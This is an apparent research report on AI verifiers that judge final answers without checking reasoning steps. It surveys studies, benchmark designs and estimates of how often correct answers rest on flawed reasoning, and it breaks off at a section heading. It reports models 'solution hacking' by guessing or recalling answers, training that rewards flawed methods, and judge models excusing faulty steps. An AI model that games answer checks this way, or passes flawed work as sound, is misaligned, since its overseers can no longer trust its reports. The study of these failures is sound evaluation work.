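# AI verifiers that judge the final answer instead of checking the reasoning steps

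## What a verifier is asked to do, and how it can reach a verdict without checking the steps

A verifier is a model that receives a problem and a solution and judges whether the solution is right. In most current work the verifier is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The solution usually comes from another language model, but it can also come from a student. It has two parts, the written reasoning steps and the final answer they lead to, and either part can be good when the other is bad.

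A student is asked for the original price of a coat that costs 80 after a 20% discount. The student writes, "20% of 80 is 20, so 80 + 20 = 100." The answer is correct, but only because two mistakes cancel. The student took 20% of the sale price instead of the original price, and also miscalculated 20% of 80, which is 16. With correct arithmetic, the student's method would give 96.

The student's method fails on a second coat that costs 60 after 25% off. The original price was 80, since three quarters of 80 is 60, but the method adds 25% of 60, which is 15, and gives 75. In general, for a sale price p and a discount d written as a fraction, the original price is p/(1 − d) and the method gives p(1 + d). Because (1 + d)(1 − d) = 1 − d², the method's answer is too low by a fraction d² of the original price, which is 4% for the first coat and 6.25% for the second. The method is therefore wrong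 for any discount above zero, and only the arithmetic slip hid this for the first coat.

### Three verifiers on one solution

In step checking, a verifier tests whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. For example, it would reject a solution after finding that the step "20% of 80 is 20" is false.

Another verifier solves the problem itself. The sale price of 80 is 80% of the original price, so the original price is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The student's answer is also 100, so the verifier accepts the solution. This method, solve-and-compare, is one form of answer matching, which means reaching a verdict from the final answer regardless of the steps.

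A verifier can also read the steps, find an error, and excuse it. For example, it may find that 20% of 80 is not 20, but accept the solution anyway because 20% of the original price of 100 is 20 and the total comes out right, so it concludes that the student must have meant that. This reasoning is circular because it uses the answer to justify the step that was supposed to produce it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, use the term "answer confirmation bias" for a verifier's tendency to overlook or excuse flawed steps because the final answer is correct.

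Both kinds of acceptance appear in real transcripts. Sun and colleagues had reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, grade worked solutions from 0 to 3 strictly on the validity of the reasoning. In one problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days. The solution's lines were scrambled, so it added 22 hours to 11 hours before deriving either figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recomputed every value, found each one somewhere in the solution, described the order as "not ideal" and gave full marks. In another problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution noted that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then concluded that the stops were 25 miles apart. DeepSeek-R1 noted that the 15 miles never appeared, but inferred that the student had used the figure "internally" without writing the step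 down, and also gave full marks. The grading instructions listed logical leaps among the errors that lose marks, although a lenient teacher might well have excused the missing subtraction.

Verifiers can fail to check the steps in logical deduction as well as in arithmetic. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark, describes a solution that concluded "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker, which tests mechanically whether a conclusion follows from the cited premises, rejected the step, but the language models acting as judges passed it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

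### Checking an answer and checking a derivation

A long-standing piece of advice is to solve a problem before judging someone else's solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* reproduces an OpenAI example in which a tutoring model must compare the student's solution with its own instead of relying on the student's, which may be incorrect. This precaution makes sense when a wrong solution is persuasive. *ODSA* (2026), a problem-solving system built from language models, goes further by withholding the steps from its verifier, which sees only the problem and the proposed answer. The verifier tries to refute the answer by substituting it into the problem's conditions and testing boundary cases. If it can't refute the answer, it solves the problem itself to confirm.

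In the coat example, a verifier can check the answer with one line of substitution, since 20% off 100 leaves 80. This confirms that the original price was 100, but not that the student's written steps establish it. A verifier can therefore check the answer perfectly and have no information about whether the derivation is valid.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model that cannot tell if an answer is correct can reliably judge the reasoning behind it, since judging a whole chain usually takes more ability than judging its final answer. This doubt has some force for hard problems, but finding one bad step can be much easier than solving the problem. In the coat example, a verifier can see that 20% of 80 is 16 without knowing the original price. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that people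 can find faults in a proof without a reference solution. Solving the problem may help a verifier understand the steps, but the verifier still has to read them.

### Where the verdicts part

All three verifiers would agree on most solutions to the coat problem. They would disagree only when the steps and the answer differ in quality, as the following table shows.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
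|---|---|---|
| **All steps sound** | "80 is 80% of the price, and 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100." Answer matching accepts, correctly. | "80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. Answer: 10." Answer matching rejects: correct about the answer, wrong about the working. |
| **Some step flawed** | "20% of 80 is 20, so 80 + 20 = 100." Answer matching accepts: correct about the answer, wrong about the working. | "20% of 80 is 16, so 80 + 16 = 96." Answer matching rejects, correctly. |

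Almost no solutions have sound steps and a wrong answer, because if every step follows from the problem, so does the answer. The exceptions are mostly copying errors. Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025), for a school mathematics paper, tells examiners to mark the correct answer in the working when a candidate miscopies it onto the answer line.

The important case here is a solution that has flawed steps but a right answer, which this report calls a correct-answer flawed solution. Sound reasoning leads to right answers, but flawed reasoning can too, so a right answer is weak evidence that the steps are sound. The share of right answers that rest on flawed steps varies a good deal with the problems and the model solving them. A verifier that passes one of these solutions has made a false acceptance if it is judged on the steps, but no error if it is judged on the answer. A verifier's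 error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of error it counts.

A verifier can therefore grade accurately without ever checking a step. Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on solutions whose steps and final answer were either both correct or both wrong. Every model correctly graded at least 90.5% of the correct solutions and at least 97.4% of the wrong ones. These scores don't show whether the models checked the steps, because each model could also solve at least 94.7% of the problems unaided. A grader that solved each problem itself and compared only the final answers would have scored about as well.

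### The kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier to set up is a general-purpose language model that is given the problem, the solution and an instruction to judge it. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, calls this generative verification because the model writes out its criticism, and likens it to a teacher commenting in the margins of a test paper. The instruction can be quite specific. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a "forward" verifier must break the solution into small checkable steps and examine them one at a time before giving a verdict. A companion "backward" verifier starts from the conclusion and traces back to see whether the question and established facts justify it. Read literally, the backward instruction would let the coat solution through, since the facts of the problem do justify 100, but the forward instruction would not. A model may not follow either instruction,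 however, as happened with the graders of Jake's and Henry's solutions, despite clear instructions to judge the reasoning.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, given the problem and all the steps before it. Developers often take the lowest score as the verdict on the whole solution, on the principle that reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. Suppose a PRM gives the student's false percentage 0.1 and the addition 80 + 20 = 100, which is correct as addition, 0.9. The minimum is 0.1, so the solution fails. *Foundations of Large Language Models* also describes taking the average, which is more forgiving. If the solution had eight more harmless steps scored at 0.9, the average would rise to 0.82 while the minimum stayed at 0.1. Whether a PRM actually checks the steps it scores depends on what it has learned to track, and developers often produce the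 training labels by seeing whether a model that continues from a step reaches the right final answer.

The last kind compares an answer with a reference, a correct answer supplied in advance. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, these verifiers extract the final answer, put it into a standard form and test whether it equals the reference, using rules about text, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. Math-Verify, a software library from the company Hugging Face, uses rules, while CompassVerifier uses a language model, which copes better with answers in unusual forms.

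An answer checker is designed to judge only the final answer, so it would pass the coat solution, and that would not be a malfunction. Gupta and Joshi argue that accepting a right answer from flawed steps is a false acceptance only if the designer wanted the verdict to reflect valid reasoning. Answer checkers do make errors, chiefly by rejecting right answers that look different from the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. Ignoring the working becomes a problem when someone treats the verdict as a judgment of the working, or when a model instructed to judge the working checks only the answer.

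*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) and *OPV* (2025) both distinguish process-based verifiers, which check the reasoning step by step, from outcome-based verifiers, which judge the final result. These labels are useful for describing what a verifier is designed to do, but they do not show how a particular verifier reaches its verdicts.

### What people use verifiers for

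One use of a verifier is best-of-N selection, in which a model produces N solutions to the same problem and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Whether the verifier can just solve the problem itself and compare final answers depends largely on how the solution will be used. If the customer only wants the price of the coat, a verifier that reliably picks solutions ending in 100 is good enough, but if the customer will read the explanation or apply the method to the next coat, the reasoning has to be correct too.

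Verifiers are also used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard way to improve reasoning models. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded solutions more likely in future. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four solutions to the coat problem: the sound one, the student's, and two that end in 96. An answer checker gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the other two solutions get an adjustment of −1, while the sound solution and the student's each get +1, which means training reinforces the student's bad method as strongly as the sound one.

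A developer who cares only about final answers may tolerate flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, particularly if bad methods usually lead to wrong answers and so do worse over many problems. Proofs need their steps checked, because the task already states the conclusion and the whole value lies in the steps. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that scores a proof without any reference: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They used these scores as the reward for training a proof-writing model. For the hardest problems, they also selected among proofs by verifying them repeatedly, stopping early only when a proof passed all 64 checks. They report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws, so answer-based training gives models little practice at checking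 steps where it is most needed.

Grading is the oldest use, and human examiners have long had rules for cases like the coat student's. Pearson Edexcel awards 0 marks where the working makes clear that a "correct" answer came from incorrect working. Its 2025 paper has a question of the same type, where 612 is the amount left after a 15% reduction and the original amount is 720. The right answer earns all three marks "unless from obvious incorrect working". Yet the same guidance normally gives full marks for a right answer with no working, so a candidate who wrote only "100" for the coat would do better than one who wrote the student's two lines. Under AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), the student gets the benefit of any doubt about the method and is penalised only where there is no doubt that it was wrong.

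In other examinations, students must show their working. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares AI judges with expert markers on real students' work. One geometry solution in it reaches the correct area but never solves the equations for the side lengths or rules out an invalid condition. The experts gave it 9 marks out of 14, but the AI judge, Google's Gemini, described it as completely correct.

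## Estimating how many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

Answer matching checks only the final answer, so it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. How much it misses depends on the share of solutions with the right final answer that contain a flawed step.

### What moves the flawed share

Suppose a solver reasons soundly in a fraction s of its attempts, and sound reasoning always gives the right answer. Of its flawed attempts, a fraction g reach the right answer anyway. The flawed share of its right answers is then

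(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

If a solver reasons soundly 90% of the time and 10% of its flawed attempts reach the right answer by luck, then 0.01/0.91, or about 1%, of its correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. On harder problems, the same solver might reason soundly only 30% of the time. Even if flawed attempts succeed no more often than before, the share rises to 0.07/0.37, or 19%, because sound solutions are rarer and flawed attempts are more common. If the harder problems also have only two possible answers, flawed attempts are right about half the time, and the share rises to 0.35/0.65, or 54%.

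Problem difficulty and the solver's strength therefore mainly affect s, while how easy the answer is to guess mainly affects g. Training can change both, because rewarding right answers may improve a model's reasoning but may also make it better at guessing an answer and checking that it fits.

### Estimating it from a sample

The direct method is to collect the solver's solutions to the problems of interest, keep those with right answers, draw a random sample and have competent people read every step. If they find flaws in k of n solutions, the estimated share is F = k/n, with a margin of error of roughly 2√(F(1 − F)/n). Finding 20 flawed solutions in 100 gives 20%, plus or minus 8 points, and halving that margin takes 400 solutions. Several solutions to one problem often share a flaw, so they provide less information than the same number of solutions to different problems.

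Agreeing on what counts as a flaw is harder. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for locating the first faulty step in a solution, counts calculation errors, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see reference solutions. Three of them had to agree on each verdict, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three out of five agreed. On the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions eventually labelled sound but only 48% of those labelled flawed. The discarded solutions were therefore probably flawed more often than those kept, so the published shares of flawed solutions may be somewhat low.

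A model can annotate solutions more cheaply than people can, but its errors distort the count. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro judge 859 solutions with right answers. People found flaws in 304 (35%). Gemini flagged 388 (45%), made up of 295 of those 304 and 93 of the 555 sound solutions. Researchers can use a set of human labels like this one to correct a model's count. If F is the true share of flawed solutions, and the model flags a fraction d of flawed solutions and a fraction e of sound ones, it will flag a share f = dF + e(1 − F) overall, so F = (f − e)/(d − e). Here d is 0.97 and e is 0.17, which corrects Gemini's 45% to 35%.

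### What human annotators have found

Zheng and colleagues took solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families on four problem sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the same four sets but only one solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They sampled eight solutions per problem, randomly selected some with correct answers, and annotated those by hand. The share with flawed reasoning again grew with difficulty, and because there was only one solver, a different mix of solvers on the harder sets cannot explain the growth.

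In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied two stronger solvers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both reasoning models trained with rewards for right answers. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 problems: 86 from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 62 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 56 from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that draws on an online forum for competition mathematics. Of the 204 problems, 58 ask for a proof and 146 for an answer. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each annotation went through three rounds of review, each by a different expert.

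Mang and colleagues used two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, one rewarded in training for correct answers and the other for sound reasoning. The comparison below uses the human verdicts from all three annotated datasets.

| Problems | Solvers | Flawed among right answers | Annotated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Twelve open models | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | Zheng and colleagues |
| MATH | Twelve open models | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | Zheng and colleagues |
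| MATH, 50 problems | Two 4B models | 44 of 316 (13.9%) | Mang and colleagues |
| AMC 2023 (US contest) | Two 4B models | 107 of 236 (45.3%) | Mang and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 (harder US contest) | Two 4B models | 29 of 71 (40.8%) | Mang and colleagues |
| OlympiadBench | Twelve open models | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | Zheng and colleagues |
| OlympiadBench, 50 problems | Two 4B models | 124 of 236 (52.5%) | Mang and colleagues |
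| Omni-MATH | Twelve open models | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | Zheng and colleagues |
| OpenMathReasoning | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | 22 of 52 (42.3%) | Guo and colleagues |
| China preliminary round | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | 24 of 52 (46.2%) | Guo and colleagues |
| IMO | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | 13 of 13 (100%) | Guo and colleagues |

(Guo and colleagues' text gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but in their table 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, and only that reading fits their overall total.)

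Correct answers rarely rest on flawed reasoning on grade-school problems, but roughly one in six do on MATH, and between a third and a half do on most harder sets. The IMO figure comes from only 13 solutions, but it is not surprising, because IMO problems that have a short answer typically ask for all the functions or numbers with some property, and finding a candidate is much easier than proving there are no others.

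In Mang and colleagues' study, 38% of the correct answers (152 of 403) from a model rewarded for right answers rested on flawed reasoning. For a model rewarded for sound reasoning, the share was 33% (153 of 457), a smaller difference than one might expect. The second model produced more sound solutions, 304 against 251, but about as many that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

### The kinds of flaw, and which ones matter

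A flawed step does not always mean a bad method. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 correct answers that the answer-rewarded model reached through flawed reasoning into six kinds. For each of their examples, the last column of the table below adds a changed problem on which the same reasoning would fail.

| Kind of flaw | Cases | Example | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; the solution is x = 2 | An equation that x = 0 also solves |
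| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 12/24, where cancelling the 2s also gives 1/4 |
| Overgeneralising | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | "n² + n + 41 is always prime", which first fails at n = 40 |
| Miracle steps | 21 | After confused working, writes x = 1003 with no derivation | A problem whose answer the model cannot recall or guess |
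| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | A fixed perimeter of 12 with one side fixed at 5 |
| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | The same question asking for x |

One solution can contain several kinds of flaw. When asked for all pairs of functions satisfying an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked this pair only at n = 1, and it confused applying f twice with squaring when it argued that no other pair works.

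Some flawed steps are harmless because the rest of the solution establishes the answer without them. In one of Mang and colleagues' problems, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. One solution showed that two rounds return any point to its original position, so six rounds do too, and the starting point is (−7, −1). The solution then includes an unnecessary check with a miscopied coordinate, (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), but it is complete without that check.

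The other solution undid the process one operation at a time but counted each operation as a whole round, so after six operations it had undone only two rounds instead of six. It still arrived at (−7, −1) because any even number of rounds changes nothing. If the question had said four rounds, the same method would have undone four operations and given (−7, 3), while the right answer would still be (−7, −1). Both solutions contain a false step and count towards the flawed share, but only the second would mislead a student who copied the method.

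None of these studies reports how many flaws are harmless in this sense. The closest category in the taxonomy is irrelevant errors, which make up 15 of 131 cases. Adding neglected conditions, which a lenient marker might excuse, brings the total to 49, or 37%. By this rough estimate, most of the flaws in that sample mattered.

To investigate where the right answers in solutions with miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of those with other flaws. The researchers think the model had probably memorised many of these answers before the reward training began, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.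 The comparison also rests on few cases, and some of the lists look more like estimates than memories. For a question whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810. Either way, the model could often reach the answer without the derivation, so a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seems.

Stronger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues gave four of them 32 questions and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The team chose questions on which every correct answer from its small model had been flawed, so these figures don't estimate how common flaws are in general. On one question, about two rectangles with the points D, E, C and F on a line, all four models overlooked the different orders in which those points could lie.

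### Shortcuts in newer models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in eleven mostly newer models. They call it "solution hacking", which means reaching a right answer by search, enumeration, guessing or recall when the problem calls for a derivation. In one chemistry example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits, but did not rule out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%) because it never calculated their percentages.

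The team collected 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. A panel of three models judged the solutions. Among answers credited as correct, GPT-4.1 had the highest hacked share, 44.1%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview the lowest, 8.2%. The team included GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak reference, and the next highest share was 28.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini's share is not directly comparable with those of models outside the panel, because Gemini was on the panel and could not judge its own work. Flagging one of its solutions therefore took both remaining votes, while two votes out of three were enough for models outside the panel. The lowest share for a model that faced the full panel was 11.0%, for Kimi-K3.

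Flawed reasoning can account for a large share of a weak solver's correct answers even when its hacks rarely work. Only about 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks reached the right answer, against roughly 43% for Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-4.1 solved under 6% of problems properly, so hacks still made up 44% of its correct answers. Opus 4.7 solved 33% properly, and hacks made up 21% of its correct answers.

Hacking also rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These are percentages of all solutions, right or wrong, so they do not measure how many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. Factors other than difficulty also affected the rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, one of the hardest sets, but 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that a formula is harder to guess and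 check than an integer or the name of a compound. Newer versions of a model do not always hack less. On a common set of problems, the rate for Claude Opus fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in version 4.7, then rose to 35% in version 4.8.

Instructions to the solver can considerably lower the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. The team told three models to commit to a method in advance, avoid shortcuts and abstain if they could not derive the answer. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the proportion of solutions that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The share of correct answers without a proper derivation therefore dropped from about 16% to 6%. But the models abstained on 22.5% of problems, including some they could have solved properly.

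A hacked solution does not necessarily contain a flawed step. In one of Ren and colleagues' main examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tried nearby primes until the product matched. They count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer, and a step checker would be right to accept it. Conversely, a properly derived solution can contain slips. When they ran a model-based step checker on solutions with right answers, it passed 15% of the hacked ones and flagged 53% of the clean ones. Some of those flags may be false alarms, but the share of right answers with any flawed step could well be higher than the hacked share.

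The overall rates that Ren and colleagues report may be too low, but a figure such as 8.2% for one model is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum. They describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. With those error rates, the correction formula above implies that the panel undercounts only when the true rate is over about 30%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses. However, a separate correction, based on how often experts overruled an earlier single-model judge, raised the estimates in all three subjects, in mathematics from 31% to about 37%.

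### Why one study found almost no disagreement

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report a very different result for MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. For every model they tested, the answer and working were almost always both right or both wrong. They argue this is because a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning rarely produces the right one; in other words, g is close to zero. They contrast this with choosing the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time. On that task, 26% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised 7B model.

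The results for the two-way choice match the formula's prediction, but the range of possible answers cannot fully explain the MATH-500 result. Human annotators found flawed reasoning behind 14% to 19% of correct answers to MATH problems, which have an equally wide range of possible answers. OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and functions, which are even harder to get right by chance, yet larger shares of its correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

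Differences between the solvers may explain part of the gap. A model that finds MATH easy will reason soundly nearly every time, so few flawed attempts can succeed by luck. This fits Ren and colleagues' results on the two easiest levels of MATH-500, where the models they tested got 99.5% of answers right and hacked 0.5% of solutions. The definition of a flaw also matters. Zheng and colleagues' annotators looked for the first faulty step and counted missing justifications, whereas Wang and colleagues had a model compare each solution with a known correct one. A solution that follows roughly the same route as the correct one could pass that comparison despite a missing justification or a small error.

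The biggest doubt concerns the annotator, because Wang and colleagues relied on Gemini-2.5-Pro to decide whether the working was valid. If Gemini tended to accept flawed working whenever the answer was right, it would report almost no disagreement however common the flaws were. Gemini can find such flaws. When Mang and colleagues gave the same model a list of the six kinds of flaw to look for, it flagged 94 of their 316 right-answer MATH solutions, including all 44 that people considered flawed. The number of flaws it reports evidently depends a great deal on its instructions.

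For small open models on MATH, the human counts of 14% to 19% are therefore the better guide. The true share on MATH is probably much lower for the strongest models, but none of these studies had people check it.

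## Building a test that answer matching cannot pass

ProcessBench shows how well answer matching can score on a test made up of ordinary solutions. Zheng and colleagues included equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from the three harder sets. They discarded the few wrong-answer solutions in which annotators found no flaw, so every remaining wrong-answer solution contains a faulty step.

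An answer matcher that always has the right answer, and only has to accept or reject each solution, would be wrong only on flawed solutions with correct answers. It would make 7 mistakes in 400 on GSM8K, an accuracy of 98%, and 259 in 1,000 on Omni-MATH, an accuracy of 74%.

| Part of ProcessBench | Sound, right answer | Flawed, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer | Accuracy of a perfect answer matcher | Highest F1 for a verifier that accepts every right answer |
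|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 193 | 7 | 200 | 98% | 98 |
| MATH | 406 | 94 | 500 | 91% | 91 |
| OlympiadBench | 339 | 161 | 500 | 84% | 86 |
| Omni-MATH | 241 | 259 | 500 | 74% | 79 |

Over the whole benchmark this verifier would judge 2,879 of 3,400 solutions correctly, or 85%, without catching any of the 521 correct-answer flawed solutions.

### What locating the first error adds

Zheng and colleagues require the verifier to give the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if there is none. In one example, a solution has to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Later steps may follow logically from the false value, so people can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct. The test avoids this disagreement by asking only for the first error.

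The score, called F1, combines two accuracies. If s is the share of sound solutions that the verifier passes, and f is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, then

F1 = 2sf/(s + f).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A verifier that passes everything has s = 1 and f = 0, so it scores 0.

An answer matcher does badly under this rule because it may detect a wrong answer without locating the error in the solution. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes critiques in which a model approves every intermediate step, then marks the last one wrong because the answer doesn't match. Suppose marking the last step wrong is right for one wrong answer in ten. On Omni-MATH, the matcher would then locate 50 of 759 errors and get an F1 of about 12.

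But a verifier can do well on ProcessBench without rejecting any solution whose final answer is right. It could read the steps only when the answer is wrong. If it then always found the first faulty step, it would get the scores in the last column of the table, from 98 on GSM8K down to 79 on Omni-MATH. Only with a higher score can we be sure that a verifier caught flaws behind right answers. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH, so it must have located the error in at least 32 of the 259 flawed solutions with correct answers. Its 88.9 on MATH is not above the table's score for that set, so we can't tell from it whether o1-mini caught any such flaws there.

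A critic can name the right step without understanding the error. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a critic picked the same faulty step as the human annotators in a problem about handshakes, then "corrected" the total to 22 when the right answer was 12. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a correction that works, but they allow the critic to be one step off, because people can often defend either of two neighbouring steps as the first error. Under these rules, o1-mini scored 38.6 on Omni-MATH. Requiring a correction is useful when the answer is wrong, but it makes the score depend on solving the problem as well as checking the solution. It also adds little when a flawed solution reaches the correct answer, if the examiner checks only the corrected answer, because the critic can copy that answer from the solution.

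### Making the test

A better test includes enough solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning to score as a separate group. Sun and colleagues built one, the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset, by corrupting the reasoning in sound solutions without changing the answers. It has 1,001 items made from 861 seed problems.

The builder begins by choosing problems that the verifier can solve, because otherwise a verifier that only compares answers can look like it is checking steps. Suppose a verifier solves 60% of the problems and rejects any solution whose answer differs from its own. It will reject 40% of the flawed solutions with correct answers because it got those problems wrong, and the test will count these rejections as detected flaws. The models that Sun and colleagues tested could solve nearly all the seed problems, so such rejections could account for only about 5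 percentage points of their detection rates. Using solvable problems also makes failures easier to interpret, since a verifier that can solve a problem should have the mathematical ability to follow the steps.

Sun and colleagues took problems and sound solutions from GSM8K, MATH and the GSM8K and MATH parts of ProcessBench, then damaged them in four ways. The table shows each kind of damage on a problem from their grading instructions. In that problem, half of 24 students are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are doing homework, and the solver must find how many are doing homework. The sound solution is "24/2 = 12. 24/3 = 8. 12 + 8 = 20. 24 − 20 = 4."

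| Kind of flaw | Items | What changes | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question loses information, and the solution stays the same | "How many students are doing homework?", followed by the full solution |
| Missing step | 228 | The solution loses a necessary step | "24/2 = 12. 12 + 8 = 20. 24 − 20 = 4." |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | The steps appear in random order | "24 − 20 = 4. 12 + 8 = 20. 24/2 = 12. 24/3 = 8." |
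| Circular argument | 256 | A language model writes a new solution that assumes its conclusion | "Only 4 students can complete the class, so 4 are doing homework." |

The missing-premise and shuffled examples are close to ones in the instructions, and the other two apply the same recipes to the same problem.

Someone then has to check every item by hand, as Sun and colleagues did, because an edit can fail to create a flaw. A deleted premise may follow from the others, a deleted step may be one that no reader needs, and shuffled steps may still be in a valid order. In the class problem, the two divisions can come in either order as long as the addition and then the subtraction follow. A random shuffle of the four steps can therefore produce 24 orders, 2 of which are sound.

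The test also needs two controls. Sound solutions with right answers show whether the verifier often rejects good work too. Flawed solutions with wrong answers show whether it can reject bad work when the answer alone reveals a mistake. VAIR has 861 of each, one for every seed problem. Sun and colleagues used the original solutions for the first control. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write plausible wrong solutions for the second, and checked that these were wrong.

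The 1,001 items come from 861 seed problems, so at least 721 seeds contributed only one damaged solution. Comparing missing steps with shuffled steps therefore mostly means comparing different problems as well as different flaws. A test builder who wants to know which flaws a verifier misses should damage each solution in all four ways.

### Asking for the verdict

On Sun and colleagues' scale of 0 to 3, a solution gets 3 if it is accurate and complete, 2 for minor errors, 1 for significant errors in reasoning, and 0 if nothing in it is correct or if it invents premises. Any grade below 3 counts as detecting the planted flaw. This is generous to the verifier, which gets full credit for deducting a single mark, even for something other than that flaw. In the control, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra withheld full marks from 9.5% of the sound solutions, so some of its detections may come from the same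 general strictness.

The instructions include six graded examples. Three cover reasoning order and missing information. Among these, a shuffled solution gets 1, a solution that invents a missing premise gets 0, and a reply that the incomplete question is unsolvable gets 3. The other three are a sound solution, a small arithmetic slip and a completely wrong solution. The rubric mentions logical leaps, but no example shows a missing step or a circular argument. Every model Sun and colleagues tested did poorly on missing steps, perhaps partly because the graders had to decide for themselves how large a gap loses marks. Adding an example of each flaw to the instructions would make that explanation less likely.

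The prompt wording and rating scale should be the same for every solution in the test. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of question-and-answer pairs. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy much. If a test used a detailed prompt for the flawed solutions and a short one for the sound controls, the difference in verdicts could come entirely from the prompts.

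### The problem with deleted premises

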